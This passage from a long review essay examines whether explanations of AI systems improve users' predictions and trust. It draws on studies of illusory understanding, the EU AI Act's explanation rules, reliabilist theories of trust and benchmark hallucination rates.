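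Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, and the explanations seemed to help them much more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the models could skip questions, which counted as wrong answers, and they skipped fewer when given explanations. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, while the share of questions it answered rose from 57% to 91%. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. The human participants had to guess every time, so their 2-point gain is a better measure of how much the explanations helped people.

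Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improved people's predictions, but a gain of 2 points with 28 people is too small to rule out chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from practice, since the phase with explanations came second. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models' explanations may be more useful. To supporters of the stricter view, the result shows why the test is necessary, because these explanations would have looked successful if the study had measured only confidence.

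### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires explanations, but not ones full enough to predict the system. The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, and for people affected by the system's decisions. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and education.

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must also give the system's level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, which would help a deployer foresee some failures.

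*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's text, gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A bank might name the debt and the job change as the main elements of a refusal, but an applicant who wanted to challenge it or apply again would also need to know that the two counted only together.

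In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. It left the date for Article 86 at 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

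### Predicting without understanding, and understanding without predicting

Critics of the stricter view can object that prediction is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. People can often predict a system from habit. Someone who has noticed that an assistant usually gives the same answer to a slightly reworded question will predict many of its answers without knowing why it gives them. When Hong and Roth changed only a quantity word, participants were right 82% of the time before they saw any explanation. Many people who did well on such easy follow-ups had assumed that the answer would stay the same.

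People can also understand a system they can't predict. An engineer who fully understands a lottery machine can't tell which ball will come out. The designers of the 2013 music recommender fully understood its method, but they could not have run 100 decision trees in their heads to predict the next song. And a person who understands sampling knows they can't predict the exact words of a chat assistant's reply.

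Supporters of prediction tests can answer much of this objection by choosing better questions. Predictions made from habit fail when a question changes something that matters to the answer, as they did on the follow-ups that reversed an assumption. Where chance plays a part, the test can ask about the range of outcomes. The engineer can say that every ball is equally likely, and the person who understands sampling can say that a second reply will probably be worded differently.

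This defence treats prediction as evidence of understanding, and that evidence is only as good as the questions asked. A person who predicts correctly may still be unable to say why, which is a reason to ask for an explanation as well. But someone who can't answer any "what if" question about a tool can hardly be said to understand it, however highly they rate their own understanding.

### What a full explanation costs the reader

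The other common objection is that full explanations take too much effort. Kulesza and colleagues found that people thought complete explanations were worth the effort, but they had agreed to spend up to two hours in a study with a researcher beside them. One question about benefits also asked them to suppose the recommendations would improve. Kulesza and colleagues cite another study in which users who had no control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any explanation. Someone planning a week of dinners is probably closer to those users. Experiments that vary how much detail appears with an assistant's answer are a more direct test of how such people respond.

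If readers won't put up with a full explanation, Kulesza and colleagues recommend simplifying the individual rules while still covering the whole system. In their experiment, explanations of this kind gave people a fairly good understanding of the system for little effort, but people trusted them least. Telling readers that the rules are simplified might help, although the experiment did not test this.

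Explanations can also be full without being long. Sokol and Flach recommend filling the most gaps in understanding with the fewest arguments and letting users adjust the level of detail. Users may also learn faster by trying a system than by reading about it. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on teaching the programming language Smalltalk, in which short explanations combined with exploration worked up to a hundred times faster than traditional teaching. A user who asks an assistant the same question in three new conversations can see within a minute or two how much its replies vary.

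How much an explanation must contain also depends on which predictions the user needs to make. Someone who uses a chat assistant may need to know whether it will search the web, can open an attached file, and will remember today's conversation tomorrow. Its developers can answer each of these questions in a sentence or two, and a user can check the answers. But no explanation of tokens, training and sampling, however long, would let a user predict every factual error, such as which minor medieval kings the assistant will get wrong.

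## The case for resting trust on test results instead of understanding

A tester can ask a chat assistant about several hundred minor medieval kings and count its mistakes, even though nobody can predict which kings it will get wrong. Some writers think that this count is what users need. People are right to take medicines and board aircraft whose workings they couldn't describe, because others have tested them and recorded what went wrong. Someone deciding whether to paste an assistant's figures into a report would likewise gain more from a record of how often it makes mistakes, and on what kinds of question, than from an explanation of tokens and sampling.

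This view requires less of experts than the division of cognitive labour does, because nobody has to understand the mechanism as long as somebody has measured the results.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019 for machine-learning systems that help doctors with diagnosis and prediction. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, and their explanations deserve trust because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors rarely know as much. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. By this reasoning, a neural network is more like lithium than like a bridge or an aircraft, which engineers understand even if passengers don't.

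Convincing explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than an explanation of why it should. A neural network that finds disease in eye scans is opaque, but so is much of a doctor's judgement about how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. Choosing a simpler model because hospital staff can follow it harms patients if that model misses more cases.

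London wants regulators to limit even an accurate system to the specific tasks on which developers have shown that it works, much as a drug's approval lists the conditions it treats. Trials should compare the system with current practice and measure what happens to patients, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards. These limits would be harder to set for a chat assistant, which people use for subjects as varied as cooking, tax and medieval history.

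A well-known pneumonia model shows why it matters what task a model is used for. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely than others to die. They did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replies that the original model correctly predicted who would die *given current care*, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question.

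That reply is fair, but an accuracy test on similar records would not have revealed the danger. Finding it by testing would have required a trial of the new use, with some risk to the patients, whereas people who could inspect the model spotted the problem beforehand.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán and colleagues have developed *computational reliabilism*, a theory of when people are justified in believing what a computer produces. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) set out the theory for computer simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applied it to medical AI.

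Durán and Jongsma first argue that explanations alone can't justify trust in a model. Suppose a model labels a mole as melanoma, and a second program explains the label by pointing to the mole's colour and shape. A doctor who accepts the label because of the explanation needs a reason to believe the second program, which may have ignored important variables. A third program that explained the second would need the same justification. The doctor therefore needs a reason for trust that comes from outside the programs.

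Those grounds are evidence that the process usually gives trustworthy results. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff may trust its doses even though nobody can retrace the calculation. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

A run of correct doses could come from either system, so a hospital also needs evidence about which one it has. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence:

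- checks of the outputs against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the past successes and failures of the methods used
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma would add explanations to the list, so the theory still has a use for them.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's outputs. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had detected a real difference between the two groups' photographs. Durán maintains that nobody should believe its classifications even so, because what makes someone a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that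 played no part in the model. For Durán, a reliable system must also fit what is known about its subject, and its outputs must survive scrutiny by the relevant community.

This is more demanding than trusting a high score, and Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. Few users of a chat assistant could make such an assessment themselves, so most need someone to condense the evidence into facts they can use.

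### How often a model guesses

One such fact is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A model may answer or decline, and the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

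The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. "Guessing" is a loose name for this, since a model may also repeat an error from its training text.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort gave a wrong answer 59% of the time when it lacked a fact, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort did so 4% of the time, and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer. A user can act on these figures without knowing how either model works, for example by checking Astra's answer about a minor medieval king. The people who accepted wrong film answers from an assistant in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues had no such figures to consult.

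It is easy to misread the rate as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Three invented models, each asked 100 questions, show the difference:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 38% |
| C | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 4% |

Models A and B have the same rate, but B's answers are about three times as likely to be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 resembles model A. It has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of all the questions incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up over half of the 21% of questions it did not get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gave.

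A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. *LFM3-1.7B*, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. Users therefore need to see accuracy as well as the rate. Many tests report only accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encourages developers to build models that attempt every question.

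### Being trustworthy and being trusted

Good test results may have little effect on whether people trust a system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, which is close to reliance. It also separates a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people think it is. Test results are evidence of actual trustworthiness, but people judge it from a few cues and can overestimate or underestimate it.

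People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after either. Trust may depend on more than performance. Many people would oppose an autonomous weapon even if tests showed it was more efficient than a soldier, because they think it less moral.

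Most people never read drug trials or aircraft inspection reports, but they trust the institutions that do. *Social Explainability of AI* (Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues) tested whether explanations that point to such institutions could work for AI too. The system was an advert recommender, not a chat assistant, and the 350 British participants saw adverts with different explanations. A technical explanation listed percentages for factors such as location and search history. A social one said, for instance, that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the system. Some explanations combined a social statement with a reason such as "you have searched for carpentry tools".

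Participants' trust averaged only 2.32 on a scale from 0 to 5. Among people who rated their digital skills lowest, technical explanations produced the least trust and social ones the most. Among those who rated their skills highest, technical explanations produced more trust. Combined explanations did better overall than purely social ones.

The study supports the idea that people can trust a system without an account of its mechanism, but it doesn't show that they trusted the right things. The adverts weren't tailored to the participants, so the ratings changed with the wording alone. The line about certification gave no test results and would have been just as reassuring if it were false. Kroeger and colleagues warn that gaining people's trust is different from deserving it.

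Knowing how a system works may not determine how people respond to it either. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 post from 4TU.Ethics, a group at four Dutch universities, describes how Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary responded to ELIZA, the therapist program he built in the mid-1960s. She had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The post argues that knowing a chatbot is a mechanism is necessary but does not protect people from harmful attachment, because the problem is often what they want. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* gives the recent example of the biologist Richard Dawkins, who follows the philosophical literature on consciousness but has come to regard a chatbot as a conscious friend.

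These are anecdotes. The secretary may have been typing something private, and Dawkins disagrees with Gleick about what a chatbot is, so he isn't an example of someone knowing one thing and feeling another. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for explanations as protection, but it doesn't help the case for test results, because a person can know a model's hallucination rate and still believe whatever it outputs.

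### The case at hand and changed conditions

A system with a good average record can still get a particular answer wrong. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one grave error can be enough reason to stop trusting a system, however good its record. A face-matching program's thousand correct matches don't help the innocent person it identifies as a suspect next.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that it matters whether the error was a fluke. If the program makes the same mistake when investigators run it again under similar conditions, it probably has a systematic flaw. If not, they can attribute the error to bad luck and keep their opinion of the program. Users of a chat assistant can do a similar check by asking a question again in a new conversation. Different answers suggest guessing, but getting the same answer twice doesn't show that it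 is right.

A record can also stop applying when conditions change. The guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 5 came partly from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About 37 seconds after launch, a number representing the new rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space the software allotted it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Durán accepts that reliability holds only under certain conditions and recommends suspending trust when they change. For example, a face-matching program that works on bare faces needs new tests once people start wearing masks.

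Conditions change quickly for chat assistants. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models recall without search tools or supplied documents, so its rates do not show how often an assistant goes wrong when it searches the web. The models change as well. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By December, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, on a revised set of questions. Anyone who had learned that Google's models usually guess would have been out of date. The explanation that a model predicts the next word was true of both, but a user could not have learned from it which one guessed more.

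### Who did the testing

Users can't usually check test results, and the companies that sell models publish many of those results. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that two independent testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, found no major advance in a model that OpenAI presented as its most intelligent.

Independent tests also have a problem, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or answers. It compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, which suggests that developers had not trained their models specially for the public ones. But keeping questions secret also stops outsiders from checking whether they are fair. Patients have the same difficulty with drug trials,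 though supporters of relying on test results can answer that regulators inspect the data for patients. Users of chat assistants would need inspectors with similar access.

Even an honestly run test may not measure what users need. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that most feedback on it has been negative.

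### Reasons owed to the people affected

People may be owed reasons for decisions about them, however accurate the system is. NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. She needed to know which prescriptions had counted against her in order to dispute the flag, and a high accuracy figure would not have shown her that. Durán replies that doctors should check such a serious flag against the patient's history, and that debate among experts should reveal missing cases. Both would help, but Kathryn would still depend on a doctor choosing to check her history.

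Durán and Jongsma offer a better reply by separating belief in a result from a decision to act on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Given the same prediction, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Doctors have a duty to discuss the options and their risks with the patient, or in this case the parents, and they can do so without explaining the algorithm.

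This works less well when a bank refuses someone a loan. The applicant has no options to discuss, and a record of accurate lending decisions won't show them that paying off a debt would change the outcome. London argues that limiting systems to tasks on which they have proved accurate protects people from arbitrary decisions. That limit gives the applicant some assurance that the bank isn't using a worthless model, but no way to find an error in their own file.

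*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. When a doctor makes the final decision, the patient can still ask the doctor for reasons.

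## Whether users of AI tools overrate their understanding

A short explanation does little harm if users know it is incomplete, because they can ask for more when they need it. Users who think they already understand the tool won't ask, and they may not look up its test results. How much detail an explanation should contain therefore depends partly on how well users can judge their own understanding.

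Many studies of AI explanations can't show whether users overrate their understanding, because they measure only perceived or only actual understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies from the preceding five years. It classified 22 as measuring perceived understanding and 25 as measuring actual understanding, but only nine as measuring both. Explanations generally raised perceived understanding, while their effects on actual understanding were mixed.

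### A loan model before and after a test

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who used a working model. Participants played private lenders on a website where people request loans. For each request, the model used seven facts about the applicant, such as credit history, self-employment and number of dependents, to estimate the risk of a missed payment. The model was a set of 100 decision trees, not a language model.

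The explanations were presented in a coloured table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked facts that raised the estimated risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the change, given as a Shapley value. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's estimated risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could also load more requests, or invent an applicant and see how the estimated risk changed as they altered the facts.

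Forty people from a university mailing list did the study by video call with a researcher, and 107 crowd workers with degrees did it alone online. The online group first spent five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, and answered eight questions about its predictions. In six questions, they placed an applicant's risk in one of five bands, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. At the end, participants saw their answers next to the model's.

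After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant that they could name the facts the model used and what it predicted. A 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing how much each value of each fact counted and how the facts affected one another. The average ratings were these:

| Stage just completed | Supervised group | Online group |
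|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's average rating of its own understanding from 4.33 to 4.75. After participants saw their results, the average fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers.

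Writing an explanation lowers people's ratings of how well they understand zippers, but here it had a reliable effect only in the supervised group. Those participants explored the table for 10 minutes and wrote for 11, compared with 4 and 7 minutes for the online group. Chromik and colleagues suggest that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who make the effort. That is plausible, but the researchers also recruited the groups differently, and having a researcher on a video call may make people more modest.

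Participants got most of the prediction questions wrong, but their ratings fell only after they saw their results. Users of a chat assistant seldom get this kind of feedback. For example, someone who wrongly assumes that the assistant searched the web for a train fare may never find out that it didn't.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the misunderstandings came from. They could follow individual cells in the table but struggled to tell which patterns held generally. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that the risk also depended on another fact. Some assumed that each extra dependent would change the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

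Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the study can't show whether the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 reflected real learning. Both groups did better than guessing, and the explanations may account for some of that.

### Judges and algorithms

People may overrate their understanding of an algorithm less than they overrate their understanding of another person. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner compared the two in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), in experiments with about 400 people each. In the first, participants read that either a judge or a program called COMPAS estimates whether a prisoner would reoffend if released on parole. Some rated their understanding of how the judge or the program did this before trying to explain it, and others rated it afterwards. Two further experiments compared an algorithm with recruiters who assess video interviews and with radiologists who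 read scans.

| Who or what decides | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Recruiting algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Each row compares ratings from different people, who each gave only one, so the differences can't come from asking someone the same question twice. Such repetition may explain part of the drop in other studies. But participants were instructed to write "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain something, which may have made them notice more gaps. Ratings for the algorithms also started lower, which left them less room to fall.

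Bonezzi and colleagues use *projection* to explain why people overrate their understanding of human decision-makers more than their understanding of algorithms. People imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that a judge does much the same. They do this less with an algorithm because it seems less like them. If this explanation is right, people who feel surer of their own method should also feel surer that they understand the judge's method, but not the algorithm's.

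To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to estimate the risk of reoffending, and told others that ordinary people find it very hard. Participants then rated their understanding of the judge or the algorithm, explained it and rated it again. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told the task was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was hard. For the algorithm, the drops were 0.72 and 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance.

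In another experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, which made the radiologist seem less similar to them. Their ratings later fell by only 0.36 points, against 1.06 for those who didn't do the task. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm made no reliable difference to the drop for the algorithm (0.65 with the task and 0.51 without it). Together, the two experiments are good evidence that projection causes part of the illusion about humans, but they don't explain why people also overrate their understanding of algorithms.

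In a supplementary experiment on recruiting, the illusion also led people to trust human decisions more than an algorithm's. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that projection could have the opposite effect. Someone who suspects they would favor candidates like themselves may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust the algorithm more.

The participants had read only a few lines about each algorithm and had never used it. A chat assistant writes in ordinary sentences, often in the first person, so it may seem more like a person than COMPAS does. Users might project their own reasoning onto it and overrate their understanding by more than the participants did, but the experiments did not include a chat assistant.

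### Noticing what a system cannot do

People can misunderstand a system even when it has an obvious fault. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations helped people notice such a fault. It used three small, specialised models that answer questions about images and give reasons for their answers. It did not test general chat assistants.

For half of the questions, the researchers gave the system a black-and-white copy of the picture, while participants always saw it in colour. They chose questions that the system answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it. When asked what season one picture showed, the system answered summer with colour, but without colour it answered fall, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although its copy contained no green.

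Eighty participants saw only the system's answers, and another eighty also saw the explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. For the black-and-white copies, the average colour ratings ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. So explanations that mentioned colours made people slightly more wrong about what the system could do.

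The other ratings also rose, which was not necessarily a mistake. A black-and-white picture still shows shapes, so people who rated the system higher on shapes after reading its explanations may have been more accurate. For one system, the explanations widened the gap between the ratings for colours and shapes from 0.39 to 1.02 points. Sieker and colleagues consider this weak evidence that explanations helped people find the fault, since participants tended to rate colour lowest even without explanations.

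Participants judged answers from several systems in mixed order, with and without the fault, so they couldn't gradually get to know one system as a regular user would. They rated the system's abilities, not their own understanding. The experiment shows that explanations can give people a wrong mental model, but it didn't measure how sure they were of it.

### People with training in AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on whether training in AI protects people from these mistakes. It compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in the text shown with them. One robot's text gave a reason for each move, another's only stated the move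 ("I will move right"), and the third's was a list of numbers without labels.

The numbers were estimates of how good each possible move was, which the software had learned by trial and error. They showed which move had the highest estimate, but not why. A few students worked out roughly what the numbers were.

The students ranked the robot with the numbers as less understandable but more intelligent than the one that stated its moves. Many couldn't yet make sense of the numbers but expected to be able to use them to find faults. One student was confident that this robot had a working algorithm but admitted having no idea what it would do next. People without training preferred the stated moves to the numbers on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

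Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". It is less clear whether the students overrated their understanding, because nobody asked them to predict a move or diagnose a failure. Some might have managed it with practice. But they did expect to find reasons in the numbers that weren't there, and their course had encouraged that expectation.

### Knowing more without feeling it

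People can also understand a system better without feeling that they do. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues of a student admissions algorithm. Showing people the algorithm's full workings improved their actual understanding, but the amount of information could overwhelm them and lower their perceived understanding. A later study of a financial system used similar explanations and found the opposite. Chromik and colleagues cite the same 2019 study as finding that interactive explanations improved both kinds of understanding, so the mismatch may depend on both the amount of detail and how people receive it.

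Schmude and colleagues saw something similar in their own study of 43 people without technical training. The study concerned an Austrian algorithm that was designed to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work but never went into use. Participants read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm and rated their understanding from 1 to 5. Then, alone or in groups, they used a set of 36 short explanations to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker, and rated their understanding again.

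Twenty people gave the same rating both times, 12 gave a higher one and 11 gave a lower one. The average hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.58, although participants said in interviews that their understanding had improved. One said their understanding had been good before and was still good, but was now much better informed.

Schmude and colleagues call this *calibrating understanding*. People judge how much they understand against how much they think there is to know, and an explanation can increase both. Suppose someone learns from the article that there are five things to know about the algorithm, and understands four of them. After seeing all 36 explanations, they understand 20 of the 36. They understand five times as much as before, but the share they understand has fallen from 80% to 56%, so they could reasonably rate their understanding lower.

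Individual results suggest that people's ratings of their own understanding can be a poor guide to what they understand. One participant answered all four questions correctly but lowered their rating from 4 to 3. Four others got only one answer right and gave themselves a 4 both times. However, the test was very short, and participants could look up the answers in the explanations. They also did not take the test before reading the explanations, so the evidence that they learned anything comes mainly from what they said.

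If this account is right, people can lower their ratings for reasons other than discovering an illusion of understanding. Some who used the loan model may have done so because they learned for the first time how much the facts affected one another.

### Learning a subject through a chat assistant

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (April 2026), Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides studied which ways of using a chat assistant bring perceived and actual understanding closer together. The study concerns people's understanding of a subject they learned through the assistant, and did not measure whether they understood the assistant itself.

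The 85 participants, mostly students at European universities, each used one of four versions of an assistant built on the language model Llama 4 Maverick. The standard version gave a full answer straight away. Another version, part of a system called Deep3, asked participants to explain each answer in their own words and then corrected them. A third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and a fourth gave hints but held back the solution.

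Students had 6 to 8 minutes to learn about a university-level concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers.

Students with the standard assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained the answers back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, the standard group has a rating of 91 and a score of 63, compared with 83 and 79 for the group that explained back. This conversion assumes that a given percentage means the same on both scales, which nobody has established. Even without it, the standard group rated its understanding higher and scored lower than the other group.

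The result is still tentative. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in scores on the concept could be due to chance (p = 0.073). The statistics for perceived understanding are almost identical, so they don't establish that the ratings differed either. Eleftheriou and colleagues also compare the standard group's rating of 4.65 with a score of 1.40, but that score comes from the coin puzzle, which had a maximum of 4, so it would be fairer to compare results from the same task.

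The best-supported finding concerns only actual understanding. On the coin puzzle, students who received hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than those who used the standard assistant (p = 0.002). But the hints may not fully explain the difference, because all three experimental versions also gave shorter answers and had buttons for summaries and quizzes.

Explaining back is the most promising of the four approaches for matching people's ratings to their knowledge. Unlike the participants in most studies of the illusion, these students also received corrections, so they could both notice gaps in their knowledge and fill them. Developers could try the same approach with the assistant by asking new users what it will do when someone requests a current train fare, and then showing them what happens.

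### What the right rating would be

Showing that someone overrates their understanding requires knowing what rating they should have given, which no one can look up. Chromik and colleagues defined the points on their scale by what a person knows, not by how many questions they can answer. Someone who knows which facts matter most can truthfully choose 4 and still put a 29% risk in the wrong band. An average of 2.66 right answers therefore doesn't prove that the 4.75 rating was too high.

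Ratings may also have dropped after the test because a poor result is discouraging. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they had got five of the eight questions right, nearly three times as many as guessing would give. Five out of eight looks like a poor mark in a school exam, and some people may have reacted to the mark without learning anything new about the model. Meyers and colleagues found that failing to explain one thing lowers people's ratings for unrelated things too. Chromik and colleagues did not ask about anything unrelated, so they couldn't detect a general loss of confidence.

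The better evidence is participants' confidence in each prediction. The online group was more confident than the supervised group but less accurate: its predictions were off by an average of 1.22 bands, compared with 1.07 for the supervised group. This comparison doesn't require a correct rating, though the two groups may have used the confidence scale differently.

Asking people to predict their test score would be simpler. Someone who expects six right answers and gets three has overestimated their score by three, whatever they mean by "understanding".

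### A test for today's chat assistants

A study of this kind would recruit regular users of one assistant and keep its version and settings fixed. Participants might answer 20 questions about what the assistant will do, such as whether it will search the web for a particular train fare, whether it can use something the user mentioned yesterday, and whether it will give the same date for a minor medieval king's death in a new conversation. Because replies vary, the researchers would run each case many times and ask participants to estimate how often each outcome occurred. Some questions should be ones that people would get wrong if they relied on habit or common sense, and a group that had never used the assistant should take the same test for comparison.

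Before the test, all participants would rate their understanding of the assistant and of several unrelated things, and predict their scores. One randomly chosen group would then explain how the assistant works, another would explain how a zipper works, and a third would copy out a text. All three would then repeat their ratings and predictions. If predictions became more accurate only among people who had explained the assistant, explaining it would have revealed a real gap in their knowledge. If predictions fell just as much among people who had explained a zipper, the cause would be a general loss of confidence.

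After the test, half of the participants would see their scores, and everyone would predict their score on a second set of questions. Participants who had learned how well they understood the assistant should make predictions closer to their actual scores, which for some would mean predicting higher than before. Those who were only discouraged would tend to predict too low.

The study would have to be larger than most of those described here. Because the online ratings in the loan experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, researchers would need about 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference between two groups' final ratings, or about 500 people across all three groups. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the assistant changed, since users who could predict the old version's behavior might be wrong about the new one.

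## Whether feeling that one understands an AI tool produces trust

People who feel that they understand an AI tool may trust it for that reason, whether or not the feeling is accurate. This idea contains three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that users who rate their understanding highly also tend to rate their trust highly. The second is that the feeling of understanding causes the trust. The third is that the feeling affects trust more than actual understanding does, in which case someone who wrongly believes they understand a chat assistant will trust it more than someone who can predict its behavior but feels unsure.

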